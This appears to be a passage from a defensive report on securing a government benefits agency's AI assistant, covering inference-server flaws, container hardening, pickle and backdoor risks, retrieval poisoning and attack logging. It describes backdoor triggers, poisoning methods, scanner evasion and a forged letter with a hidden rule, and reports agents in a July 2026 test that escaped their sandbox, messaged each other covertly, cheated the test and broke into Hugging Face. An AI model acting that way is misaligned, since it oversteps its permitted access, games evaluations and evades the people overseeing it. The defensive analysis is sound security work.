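The benefits agency would be at little risk from either flaw if it ran only its own images on machines it did not share. A malicious image from a compromised supplier could still reach a machine kept off the internet. Wiz concludes that containers should never be the only barrier between tenants, and recommends adding a stronger one such as a virtual machine. Wiz sells cloud security software, but NSA and CISA's *Kubernetes Hardening Guide* (2022) also rates virtual machines as the stronger form of isolation. An agency that rents a hosted model should ask its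 provider whether other tenants' containers run on the same kernel.

### Flaws in the inference servers

An attacker can exploit a vulnerability in the inference server even if the container image isn't malicious. Researchers have found several serious vulnerabilities in widely used software: vLLM, Nvidia's Triton server, and Ray, which spreads AI work over many machines.

| Software | When | What went wrong | What the attacker needed |
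| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM with the Mooncake add-on (CVE-2025-32444) | April 2025 | It turned incoming messages into program objects without checking who had sent them | Access to an internal network port |
| Triton (CVE-2025-23319 and two related flaws) | August 2025 | An error message revealed the name of a private memory area, which helped outsiders to tamper with it | Permission to send requests |
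| Ray (CVE-2023-48022) | Known since 2023, with new attacks in 2025 | It ran submitted jobs without asking for a login | Access to the job interface |
| vLLM (CVE-2026-22778) | Early 2026 | A media decoder had a memory flaw, and an error message made it easier to exploit | Permission to send images and video |

All four flaws could let an outsider run code on the server, and none depended on how the model behaved. Their causes have long been familiar in software security. Engineers designed much of this software for research clusters, where every machine on the network is trusted, and Ray's developers long maintained that operators should keep it on a protected network. Flaws also spread when projects copy each other's code. In November 2025 the security company Oligo traced one unsafe way of receiving messages through inference software from Meta, Nvidia and others, including vLLM.

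A closed network would have kept most attackers away from the Mooncake and Ray flaws. It would have given less protection against the other two, because those attacks look like ordinary requests. If the benefits assistant passed claimants' uploads to vLLM as images or video, a claimant could have supplied the hostile file without access to the agency's network. The agency can reduce this risk by first converting every upload to a plain format in a separate, disposable container.

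Once an intruder controls the inference server, container hardening makes it harder for them to reach the host, the other containers and the internet. It cannot stop them from reading claimants' files as they pass through, because the server handles every caseworker's context in readable form.

### The hardening measures

The main US guides to container security are older than ChatGPT. NIST published its general guide, SP 800-190, in 2017. The NSA and CISA guide and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) *Container Hardening Process Guide* both date from August 2022. DISA's *Container Platform Security Requirements Guide* (2025) is newer and contains 187 requirements, but it covers container platforms in general. An agency therefore has to work out how each measure applies to an inference server.

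| Measure | Recommended in | What it does to an intruder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal, signed images | SP 800-190, DISA | Leaves fewer tools to use and blocks substituted images |
| No root user | NSA and CISA, DISA | Limits what stolen access can do |
| Read-only file system | NSA and CISA | Prevents changes to the server's own files |
| Dropped privileges | NSA and CISA | Removes common routes to the host |
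| Admission rules | NSA and CISA | Refuses containers that break the other rules |
| Network policies | NSA and CISA | Blocks movement to other systems |
| Secrets kept out of images | SP 800-190, DISA | Keeps passwords out of copied images |
| Limits on compute | NSA and CISA | Prevents one container from starving the rest |

In DISA's process for building container images, a machine with internet access downloads only the components on a list, checks their signatures and scans them for malware. A second machine with no internet access then builds the image, so a component that tries to fetch something extra fails. Scanners check the finished image, an official approves it, and the department signs it and stores it in a library called Iron Bank.

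Container images for inference servers are hard to keep minimal. They commonly include a full Python installation, gigabytes of GPU libraries and sometimes a compiler, because some servers compile GPU code at startup. All of these would be useful to an intruder. The agency can at least leave the model weights out of the image and mount them as read-only files (the next section covers checking the weights for malicious code).

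Hardening an image also doesn't determine how an agency runs it. Iron Bank stores images but doesn't run containers, so an agency could download a well-hardened image and give the container full control of the host.

Root is the Linux account with unlimited powers, and many containers use it by default without needing it. Iron Bank's *Getting Started* requires an ordinary account or a written justification for using root. Needing a GPU is rarely a good justification, since ordinary accounts can use one. A read-only file system takes a little more work because inference servers write compiled code and temporary files. The NSA and CISA guide allows separate writable directories for these files. The agency should clear those directories at every restart, because temporary files may contain pieces of prompts.

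Some privileges are granted for convenience. A server that splits a model across several GPUs needs a lot of shared memory, and vLLM's instructions list using the host's shared memory as one way to provide it. NSA and CISA include that kind of sharing among the features that attackers frequently use to break out of containers. Giving the container a private block of shared memory is safer and also works with vLLM. Kubernetes also gives each container a token for the cluster's control system by default. An inference server seldom needs this token, and an intruder could use it to attack the rest of the cluster.

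Admission rules enforce these choices. The cluster checks every request to start a container and refuses it if the container would run as root, lacks a valid signature or would have access to the host. GPUs complicate this too, because Nvidia's setup software for Kubernetes runs in privileged containers. The agency has to exempt that software and should make sure the exemption covers nothing else.

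Network policies matter most against flaws like Ray's. Kubernetes applies none by default, so every container can contact every other one. NSA and CISA advise blocking all traffic in both directions and then permitting only the connections the system needs. For an inference server, that means one port open to the application and no outgoing connections except to its storage and any partner machines. Kubernetes accepts these policies even without a network plugin that supports them, but they then have no effect.

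Passwords and keys belong in a vault that supplies them when the container starts. Kubernetes has a feature for this called Secrets, but NSA and CISA warn that it doesn't encrypt the stored values by default. DISA's guide wrongly recommends encoding such as base64 to "obfuscate and encrypt" secrets. Anyone can reverse base64 without a key, so it isn't encryption.

### Long requests and exhausted memory

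Kubernetes can cap a container's memory, processor time and number of processes, but it can't count tokens, so one long prompt can tie up an inference server without exceeding those caps.

The KV cache takes up most of the GPU memory left over after loading the weights. For every token, a typical model stores two lists of numbers (keys and values) in each of its layers. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and each list contains 8 groups of 128 numbers at two bytes each. One token therefore needs

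2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

A 2,000-token question takes about 0.7 gigabytes of GPU memory, and a 128,000-token prompt takes about 42. Four 80-gigabyte GPUs have about 180 gigabytes left after loading this model. Four of the longest prompts at once would nearly fill that, and the other caseworkers would have to wait.

An attacker could cause this without logging in, by uploading PDFs several hundred pages long, and a claimant with a long medical history could do it by accident. The application should limit the tokens in each request and each answer, the number of requests per caseworker, and how many times the assistant may call its tools before it stops. It should split long files rather than reject them, which would penalize the people with the most evidence.

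### The Air Force's NIPRGPT

NIPRGPT was a chatbot that the US Air Force Research Laboratory built and released in June 2024. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) reports that independent assessors checked it against DISA's container hardening guide, among other standards. A certified Defense Department red team also tested the infrastructure and the models. The system was authorized at IL5.

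Even so, the rules barred users from entering personally identifiable information, health records or anything under the Privacy Act. Entering a claim file from the benefits agency would have broken all three rules. The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025, citing cybersecurity and data governance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. Outsiders can't judge whether the Army was right about cybersecurity, because the Air Force treats the architecture as CUI. Hardened containers don't settle the data governance question of who may put which records into a chatbot.

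The Air Force shut down NIPRGPT at the end of December 2025, after about 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it. Its replacement, GenAI.mil, began with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for IL5. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that ChatGPT and Grok were added later.

### Stronger walls for code that agents write

The benefits agency might later let its assistant write short programs, for example to calculate arrears from a spreadsheet. An inference server runs the same code every day, so engineers can test it and list the system calls it needs. But nobody has reviewed a program that a model wrote seconds ago, and a malicious spreadsheet may have influenced it. Model-written code should therefore run in a sandbox that doesn't expose the host's kernel directly.

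gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, places a second, smaller kernel between the program and the host. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. Ethan Young and colleagues measured the cost in 2019. Simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long, and opening files took up to 216 times as long. Google has since reworked how gVisor handles files, so the second figure is probably far too high for current versions. Plain arithmetic runs at nearly full speed because it makes few system calls.

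Small virtual machines, often called microVMs, give each task a real kernel of its own. Amazon built one called Firecracker for its cloud. Alexandru Agache and colleagues at Amazon reported in 2020 that it starts in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than five megabytes of memory per machine, not counting what the guest's kernel uses. For a program that runs for two seconds, the startup time adds about 6%. An attacker who used a flaw like Copy Fail inside a microVM would control only that task's kernel and would still have to break through the hypervisor.

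Code that a model writes seldom needs a GPU, which makes strong isolation much easier. gVisor can pass GPU requests through to the host, but this exposes the host's driver again. The agency can run the model on GPU machines and the code it writes on cheaper machines without GPUs.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Even a carefully tested sandbox can fail if it connects to something weaker. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in isolated virtual machines, but these could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. The service was shared between runs and had its own internet access.

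OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in this service. They used the service to leave each other unauthorized messages and to reach the internet. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team blocked one route and began work that ended in rebuilding the service. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to get online and exchange messages.

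The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, to look for answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset let the intruders run code on one data-processing worker. They then took control of the machine it ran on, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. Its response included stricter admission rules.

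Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Other agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters before an alert on 19 July exposed them.

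A benefits assistant is much less likely to behave this way. OpenAI had given these models hacking tasks, reduced safeguards and a very large amount of computing for reasoning. It later found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in the same test. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and a prompt injection could lead an agent to attack. *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports warnings from former officials and security experts that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into government networks.

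An agency should treat the model as untrusted code and give it no more access than it would give a stranger's program. Every service that a sandbox can reach is effectively part of its security boundary. If the agency's agent needs software packages, it should get them from a read-only copy with a fixed list and no internet connection. The sandbox should hold no lasting credentials, share nothing writable with other tasks, and be deleted when its task ends. A separate firewall should block internet access even if the package service fails. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule that one compromised service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

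OpenAI now also isolates software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. At the benefits agency, that would include the application that reads the model's tool calls. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The incident supports their view, because OpenAI had tested this sandbox and still missed the flaws. That is a good reason to add monitoring, but it doesn't justify leaving a package service connected to the internet.

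### An email that breaks no rule

Even if the benefits agency does all of this, hardening will not stop the forged letter. The container's rules cover files, system calls and network connections, and a model that misuses its email tool uses all three just as it would to send a legitimate email. The agency therefore still needs the check on recipients in its application or mail server.

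## How are model files, training data and retrieved documents checked before use?

An agency that runs its own model has to load files from third parties onto its hardened server. It can check those files for malicious code fairly reliably, but it has no dependable way to tell whether somebody trained the model to misbehave. The assistant's policy library needs separate checks, because a false document can change an answer even if it contains no code or hidden instructions.

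### Model files that run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many developers have used it to publish model weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with inputs from the file. These instructions normally rebuild tables of weights, but a malicious file can use them to run an operating-system command that downloads more software. The command runs while the file loads, before anyone uses the model.

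*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories (project folders) created on Hugging Face in the year to June 2026. It found pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing no instructions. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file contains a header of at most 100 megabytes, which describes each table of weights, followed by the raw numbers. It is now the default format on Hugging Face. Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023) records a two-week security review of the format. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the review found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

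Safetensors protects only the weights, but a repository can also contain Python code that the model needs to load. The `trust_remote_code` setting lets the loading software run that code with the user's full privileges. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) found such code in 36,697 of Hugging Face's 2.1 million repositories. Model-file scanners reported nothing in the code that runs during loading, because they mainly inspect saved weights. The benefits agency should leave the setting off and choose a model that its inference server supports without extra code.

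### What scanners miss

Most pickle scanners compare the functions a file imports with lists of safe or dangerous ones. Qin and colleagues tested three of them and their own scanner, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The last two columns count only the files that each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Files it could read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
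| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

Lists of functions work poorly because harmless and malicious files can use the same function. DITTO instead traces what the file would do and uses a language model to judge whether the behaviour is suspicious. Its creators also assembled the test set, so its lead may be smaller on other files. Its accuracy also depends on the language model used, and with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

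PickleScan's perfect detection rate did not hold for new attacks. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) built 3,000 malicious files using three methods, and neither PickleScan nor ModelScan detected any of them. Fickling flagged all 3,000, but also 2,834 of 3,000 harmless files. The restricted loader in PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, permits only functions on a list. It blocked every file made with two of the methods but only 39 of the 1,000 made with the third. In that method, the attacker persuades the victim to install a package that replaces a trusted library, which changes what a permitted function does.

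All three methods require the victim to install or download something besides the weights. An agency that builds its containers from a fixed list of packages would not do this. The agency should accept only safetensors files. If a model is available only as a pickle, staff can load it once on a disposable machine with no network, save the weights as safetensors and destroy the machine. Scanning the pickle first takes little effort, but a clean result is not a good reason to load it anywhere else.

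### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, so a match shows that two copies are identical. However, an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the published hash. A signature is stronger because the publisher creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

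A model usually consists of many files. Signing software hashes each file and lists the hashes in a manifest, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. One signature on the manifest then covers every file, including small configuration files that an attacker might alter. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, provides a tool that signs models in any format. The person checking a signature has to state whose signature they expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require, because a valid signature from a stranger proves very little. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

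A bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its base model, training datasets and software. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing software components, can also describe models and datasets.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash | The file matches the one that produced the hash | Who made it |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed exactly these files | Whether someone stole the key, and how the model behaves |
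| Bill of materials | What the publisher says went into the model | Whether the list is true and complete |

A signature does not show that a model is safe, because a publisher can sign a model it trained to misbehave. Bills of materials are also hard to verify, since nobody can reconstruct a full list of the training data from the weights. OpenSSF plans to let signatures include training data sources and model versions, which would show who made those claims but not whether they are true.

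The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes three levels of signing. An organization can sign the model file, link signatures to show which model came from which, or attach structured statements that software checks against a policy. If the benefits agency compresses a model to save memory, the publisher's signature won't match the compressed file, so the agency has to sign the new version itself and link its signature to the original's.

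### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. Ordinary tests don't reveal it because they don't contain the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that would suit an attack on the benefits assistant. The researchers fine-tuned an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a 2026 date and an extra tool call. The agent then worked normally, except that it also sent out credentials when its instructions gave the year as 2026, so an agency that tested it in December 2025 would have seen nothing wrong.

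An attacker may not need access to the developer's systems to tamper with the training data, because developers train models on public web pages that anyone can write. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. For example, an attacker who had to control 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set would need roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described next.

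In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere published evidence against that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al.).

1. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models received more training data, as is normal.
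2. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's data. Each document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens.
3. They gave the finished models ordinary text with and without the trigger, and measured how far the output turned into gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish output because they could measure it without further training. It makes the model useless whenever the trigger appears but is otherwise harmless.

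The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, using a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study is strong evidence that a larger training set does not dilute this kind of attack, but much weaker evidence that 250 web pages could plant a useful backdoor in a commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives later safety training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened another backdoor they tried. Teaching a model a behaviour such as emailing a claim file may also take more examples than teaching it to produce gibberish.

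For the benefits agency, the more immediate risk is its own fine-tuning data. If the agency fine-tuned on claimants' letters, anyone able to submit a letter could add poisoned examples. Fine-tuning only on the policy manual and invented letters would prevent this and also protect claimants' privacy.

### Finding a backdoor in 2026

Researchers can now find many backdoors in tests where they planted the backdoors themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports results for a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well on six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, finding a working trigger for most of them.

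At face value, a clean scan cuts the odds of a backdoor of the first kind by a factor of about eight. The false alarm rate is less certain, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 clean models. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

Other methods look for different evidence:

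- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches the weights for the trigger without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, but an attacker who knows about it can train a model to evade it.
- *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for prompts that resemble the trigger. For a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the method's top suggestions included "you are now deployed". None of the suggestions set off the backdoor, but they would tell a tester where to look.
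- Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values, can detect that a model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites scores above 99%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%, for models with deliberately planted backdoors.

A probe can also fail because it tests for the wrong property. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model whose developers had planted a harmless Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. Language probes still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, so a defence that checked for French in those layers would have missed the switch.

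The agency should run a trigger scanner on any open-weight model it plans to use, and repeat its own tests with different dates and languages. Passing these checks doesn't prove the model has no backdoor. The check on email recipients is more reliable because it works whether a letter or a backdoor prompted the message, but it can't prevent false summaries.

### False documents in the policy library

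An attacker can also change the documents a model retrieves without altering the model itself. Suppose the benefits agency's manual gives claimants 60 days to appeal a refused claim. An attacker adds a page to the policy library headed "How long does a claimant have to appeal?", which gives the limit as 30 days. When a caseworker asks that question, the search ranks the page highly because it closely matches her wording. The assistant answers "30 days", and a claimant on day 40 doesn't appeal because she is wrongly told the deadline has passed.

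*RAGuard* (2026) uses the term "factual poisoning" for an attack that plants false facts, contradictions of genuine evidence or faulty reasoning in a page. A prompt injection filter will not detect this because the page contains no instruction to the model.

Research on poisoned retrieval documents usually starts from PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes how the attacker writes passages that the search will retrieve and that will steer the model to the attacker's answer. In the standard test, the model reads the five passages closest to the query, so five planted passages could completely displace the real rule.

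Newer attacks are designed to look less suspicious. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) describes an attack that spreads false evidence over several varied passages, which a small commercial model helps to write. The researchers tested it on collections of 2.7 million and 5.2 million Wikipedia passages. In some tests, the attacker could not see the search system's scores or rankings. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) also cites a jamming attack, in which planted "blocker" documents stop the assistant from answering.

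Many defences filter passages after the search. *GuardRAG* (2026) retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes the suspicious ones before the model answers. It reports how often the attack succeeds, how much of the poison the filter removes, how many genuine passages the filter discards and how often the final answer is right. An agency should ask for all four figures, because a filter that discards real policy can cause the same wrong answer as the attacker. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that filters that examine only the text have a basic weakness, because the attacker chooses that text.

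Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but the benefits agency's library might hold a few thousand documents from known offices, so the agency can control who adds to it.

Only policy staff may propose adding or changing a document in the library, and a second person from the office responsible for that policy must approve the change. Caseworkers and the assistant can read the library but not write to it. Claimants' letters stay in a separate index, and the application labels every passage with its source so that letters are not mistaken for policy.

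The agency keeps a provenance record for each document, listing the issuing office, the people who submitted and approved it, the date it took effect, the version it replaced and its hash. The indexing software accepts a document only if its hash matches an approved record. This blocks a file that someone copies straight into the storage folder.

Suppose an attacker takes over the accounts of an editor and an approver and changes the appeal limit on 3 March, and a supervisor notices on 20 March. To reverse the change, staff restore the previous version and, as after a spill, purge the false one from the index, saved answers and agent memory. Then they search the logs for every answer that used the false version and reopen the affected claims. They can do this only if the application recorded which document and version each answer was based on.

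Two approvers can still miss an honest mistake, and an outdated manual harms claimants just as a forged one does. The system's answer should therefore show the passage it relies on and the passage's date, so a caseworker who knows the rule can spot the error.

### Moving a model onto a disconnected network

An agency that runs an open-weight model on a disconnected network has to do most of its checks before it transfers the model to that network. Suppose the benefits agency wants to install a 140-gigabyte model.

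1. **Download.** On a connected machine used for nothing else, staff fetch one exact version of the model. They accept only safetensors weights and check the publisher's signature. If there isn't one, they compare the hash with a copy obtained through another channel.
2. **Scan.** They run malware scanners, confirm that every file is the type it appears to be, and read the configuration files. One of these usually contains the chat template, a short program that arranges each prompt. An altered template could add hidden instructions to every request.
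3. **Test.** On an isolated machine, they run the model with the same compression, inference server and tools that caseworkers will use. They try hostile letters, several dates and a trigger scanner.
4. **Sign.** A different team reviews the results and signs a manifest of the tested files with the agency's own key. OpenSSF's tool accepts ordinary key pairs, so checking the signature doesn't have to depend on an online service.
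5. **Transfer.** Staff write the files to new media or send them through a data diode, a device that passes data in one direction only. At one gigabit per second, the transfer takes about 19 minutes.
6. **Verify.** Inside the network, staff check the signature with a public key that arrived separately and recalculate every hash. The inference server loads only models that pass.

Container images and security fixes can take the same route, without the model tests. If the process takes months, the network will run software with publicly known flaws, so the agency needs a faster path for urgent fixes. It should also keep the previous model ready in case the new one causes problems.

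### Chinese open-weight models

Because nobody can fully check a model for backdoors, the agency also has to decide whose models to trust. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, and the research institute Stanford HAI finds that these seem to have caught up with or even passed foreign rivals. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) accepts that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price the market wants.

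US federal civilian agencies can no longer use AI from DeepSeek, a well-known Chinese developer. The Department of Homeland Security published a notice of the ban on 19 October, although TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the underlying order to late July. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that the ban also covers third-party products developed using DeepSeek.

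Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, reports that the department's reasons included servers in China and the chance that the Chinese government could obtain sensitive data. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, also cites the risk of malware. Critics on the Chinese side replied that the ban stretches the concept of national security too far.

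The argument about servers is strong for DeepSeek's own chatbot but weak for a model that an agency runs itself. GSA's concern about compelled disclosure is also weak in that second case. The malware argument is weaker for a safetensors file loaded without extra code.

Bans on Chinese models such as DeepSeek will be difficult to enforce because developers build on each other's models. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as a major tracking problem. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. An agency could buy an American product without learning that it contains a Chinese model, so agencies should require a bill of materials in their contracts.

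NIST's evaluations support caution, but their conclusions differ. Its 2025 study found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But MeriTalk reports that CAISI, which ran the study, described the results as preliminary and said the measurements had known limitations.

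The security gap has since narrowed for at least one Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly available prompt injection attacks never succeeded against the model in its tests. The model also seemed to withstand adaptive attacks better than the other open-weight models tested, though not as well as closed American ones. Weak resistance to prompt injection is therefore no longer a good reason to reject every Chinese model.

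CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. An agency that tested such a model only in English could unknowingly give Chinese-speaking claimants a worse service.

The best argument for excluding these models is that a developer under pressure from its government could plant a backdoor that no current test would reliably find. The House committee likewise warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covered capability, hacking skills, prompt injection and safeguards but not backdoors, so it neither supports nor weakens this concern. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help evaluate AI when the government buys it. Those evaluations would be a sensible place to add a scan for backdoor triggers.

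Where the law leaves the choice open, it makes sense to exclude Chinese models from defence work and from writing software for government networks, where one hidden flaw could do serious damage. American models also learn from web pages that anyone can poison, but the Chinese government's power over developers is an added risk, and inspecting published weights is still too unreliable to offset it. The case for exclusion is weaker for an assistant that only searches public policy manuals, because it holds no secrets and staff can check its answers against the source.

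## How would an agency detect an attack, and how fast must it respond?

Checks on models and documents will miss some attacks, so the benefits agency also has to notice an attack that has succeeded and work out what it did. This is hard with the forged doctor's letter, because the caseworker received a sensible summary of a back injury and there may be no complaint until the man turns up at his former partner's new home.

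Most of the agency's existing alarms would not go off, because the PDF contained no malware, the login was genuine and the email left through the agency's own mail server. Many organizations also scan outgoing mail for bulk leaks, such as a list of Social Security numbers, but this email contained one person's address, as many of the agency's legitimate emails do.

### What the log has to contain

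An investigator needs more than an ordinary application log to reconstruct the attack. The log would show that the caseworker opened a claim and the assistant sent an email, both of which happen on a normal day.

| Record | What it shows about the forged letter |
| --- | --- |
| User, claim and time | Whose request set off the attack, and that she was entitled to open the claim |
| Exact model version, system prompt and settings | Which model obeyed the letter, so that testers can try the letter on it again |
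| Retrieved documents, with versions and hashes | That the new letter was in the context, and so who uploaded it |
| Full context, or its hash | The hidden rule, in the form in which the model received it |
| Every tool call, with its inputs and result | The "verification" address and the contact details sent to it |
| Output | A summary that did not mention the email |
| Filter scores and approvals | Whether a classifier scored the letter, and whether anyone approved the email |

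The tool call is the best place to start because it contains an email address that appears nowhere in the agency's records. An investigator can find the letter by searching the logged context for that address. The log has to keep the text as the software extracted it, because someone who opens the PDF sees only the text about the back injury.

A hash of the context takes up almost no space and reveals almost nothing about a long text, but an investigator can't recover the context from it. The hash is useful only if the application also records the version of the system prompt, the caseworker's question and the identifier of each document. An investigator can then rebuild the context and compare hashes, but they will match only if the agency has kept old versions of its prompts, documents and text-extraction software.

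Replaying the rebuilt context may not reproduce the attack, because a model's output is partly random. The agency therefore also needs the original output and tool calls. The application should record these itself, because a model may give a false account when asked what it did. FedRAMP (2026) applies the same principle to providers' evidence. Its definitions rule out generative AI as a source of factual records about a system's state.

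### Logging less without losing the evidence

A log that stores full prompts duplicates the claim files. An agency that logs only times and user names protects claimants' privacy, but it could never discover how the man got the address.

The benefits agency can avoid most of this conflict by keeping two logs. The first holds identifiers, hashes, tool names and recipients, and goes to the security team. The second holds the text of questions and answers, encrypted with a separate key. Opening the second log requires two people and a written reason. Documents stay in the claim store, which already has access rules, and the logs only refer to them. This works only if the claim store keeps old versions, because otherwise an attacker could replace the letter and the logged hash would no longer match any stored document.

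Masking names and numbers before they reach the log also helps, but masking software misses some details and can remove an address that an investigator needs. Hashing protects short values less than it appears to, because there are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers and anyone with a laptop can hash them all to find the match. A keyed hash prevents this because it also requires a secret value.

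If the security team uses an AI tool to summarize the logs, that tool will also read the hidden rule and could follow it, so it should not be able to send messages or change settings.

### What M-26-14 requires

On 22 May 2026, the White House budget office (OMB) issued new logging rules for US civilian agencies in memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). It replaced a 2021 memorandum that had made agencies store vast amounts of data with no clear use. The new rules are meant to help agencies spot suspicious activity in real time and investigate after a compromise. They cover systems that contractors run for an agency, but not national security systems or certain defence and intelligence systems.

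Agencies must collect logs that let them determine, among other things:

- who performed an operation
- which data someone accessed, changed or destroyed
- how much data an incident affected, and of what types
- how the attacker got in

The memorandum has no rule for logging prompts, and mentions AI only as a threat and as a tool for analysing logs. But an agency would struggle to work out how a prompt injection got in without knowing which documents the model had read, so the last item gives a security team a good argument for keeping a record of those documents.

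Agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable from an archive for a year. Analysts can run detection on searchable logs immediately. However, the memorandum's own progress scale requires only three months of searchable logs at Level 3, the highest level with a deadline, and six months at Level 4. Given this inconsistency, six months is the safer reading.

The deadlines run from the release of a technical guide that CISA had to publish within 90 days, by 20 August. If CISA published it that day, agencies would have to reach Level 1 by 18 December 2026 and Level 3 by early July 2027. At Level 3, an agency must keep logs covering at least 90% of a system's inventoried hardware and software, encrypt those logs, and regularly hash them to reveal tampering.

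After a suspected compromise, agencies must also give logs to CISA and the FBI on request, as far as the law allows. This is another reason to keep two logs. The benefits agency could hand over the first within hours while its lawyers consider whether the FBI should receive claimants' medical details.

### Canaries, tool sequences and output scans

Some detectors rely on rules that an attacker cannot easily defeat with persuasive text. One is a canary record, a fake entry that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. The benefits agency could add a few invented claimants to its database and raise an alarm whenever someone reads one. This works well against a thief or an agent collecting claims in bulk. It would not detect the forged letter attack, which took data from a single real claim. A canary in the search index causes more false alarms, because an innocent question can match it. A random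 string in the system prompt can also serve as a canary. If it appears in an answer, the model is revealing its hidden instructions.

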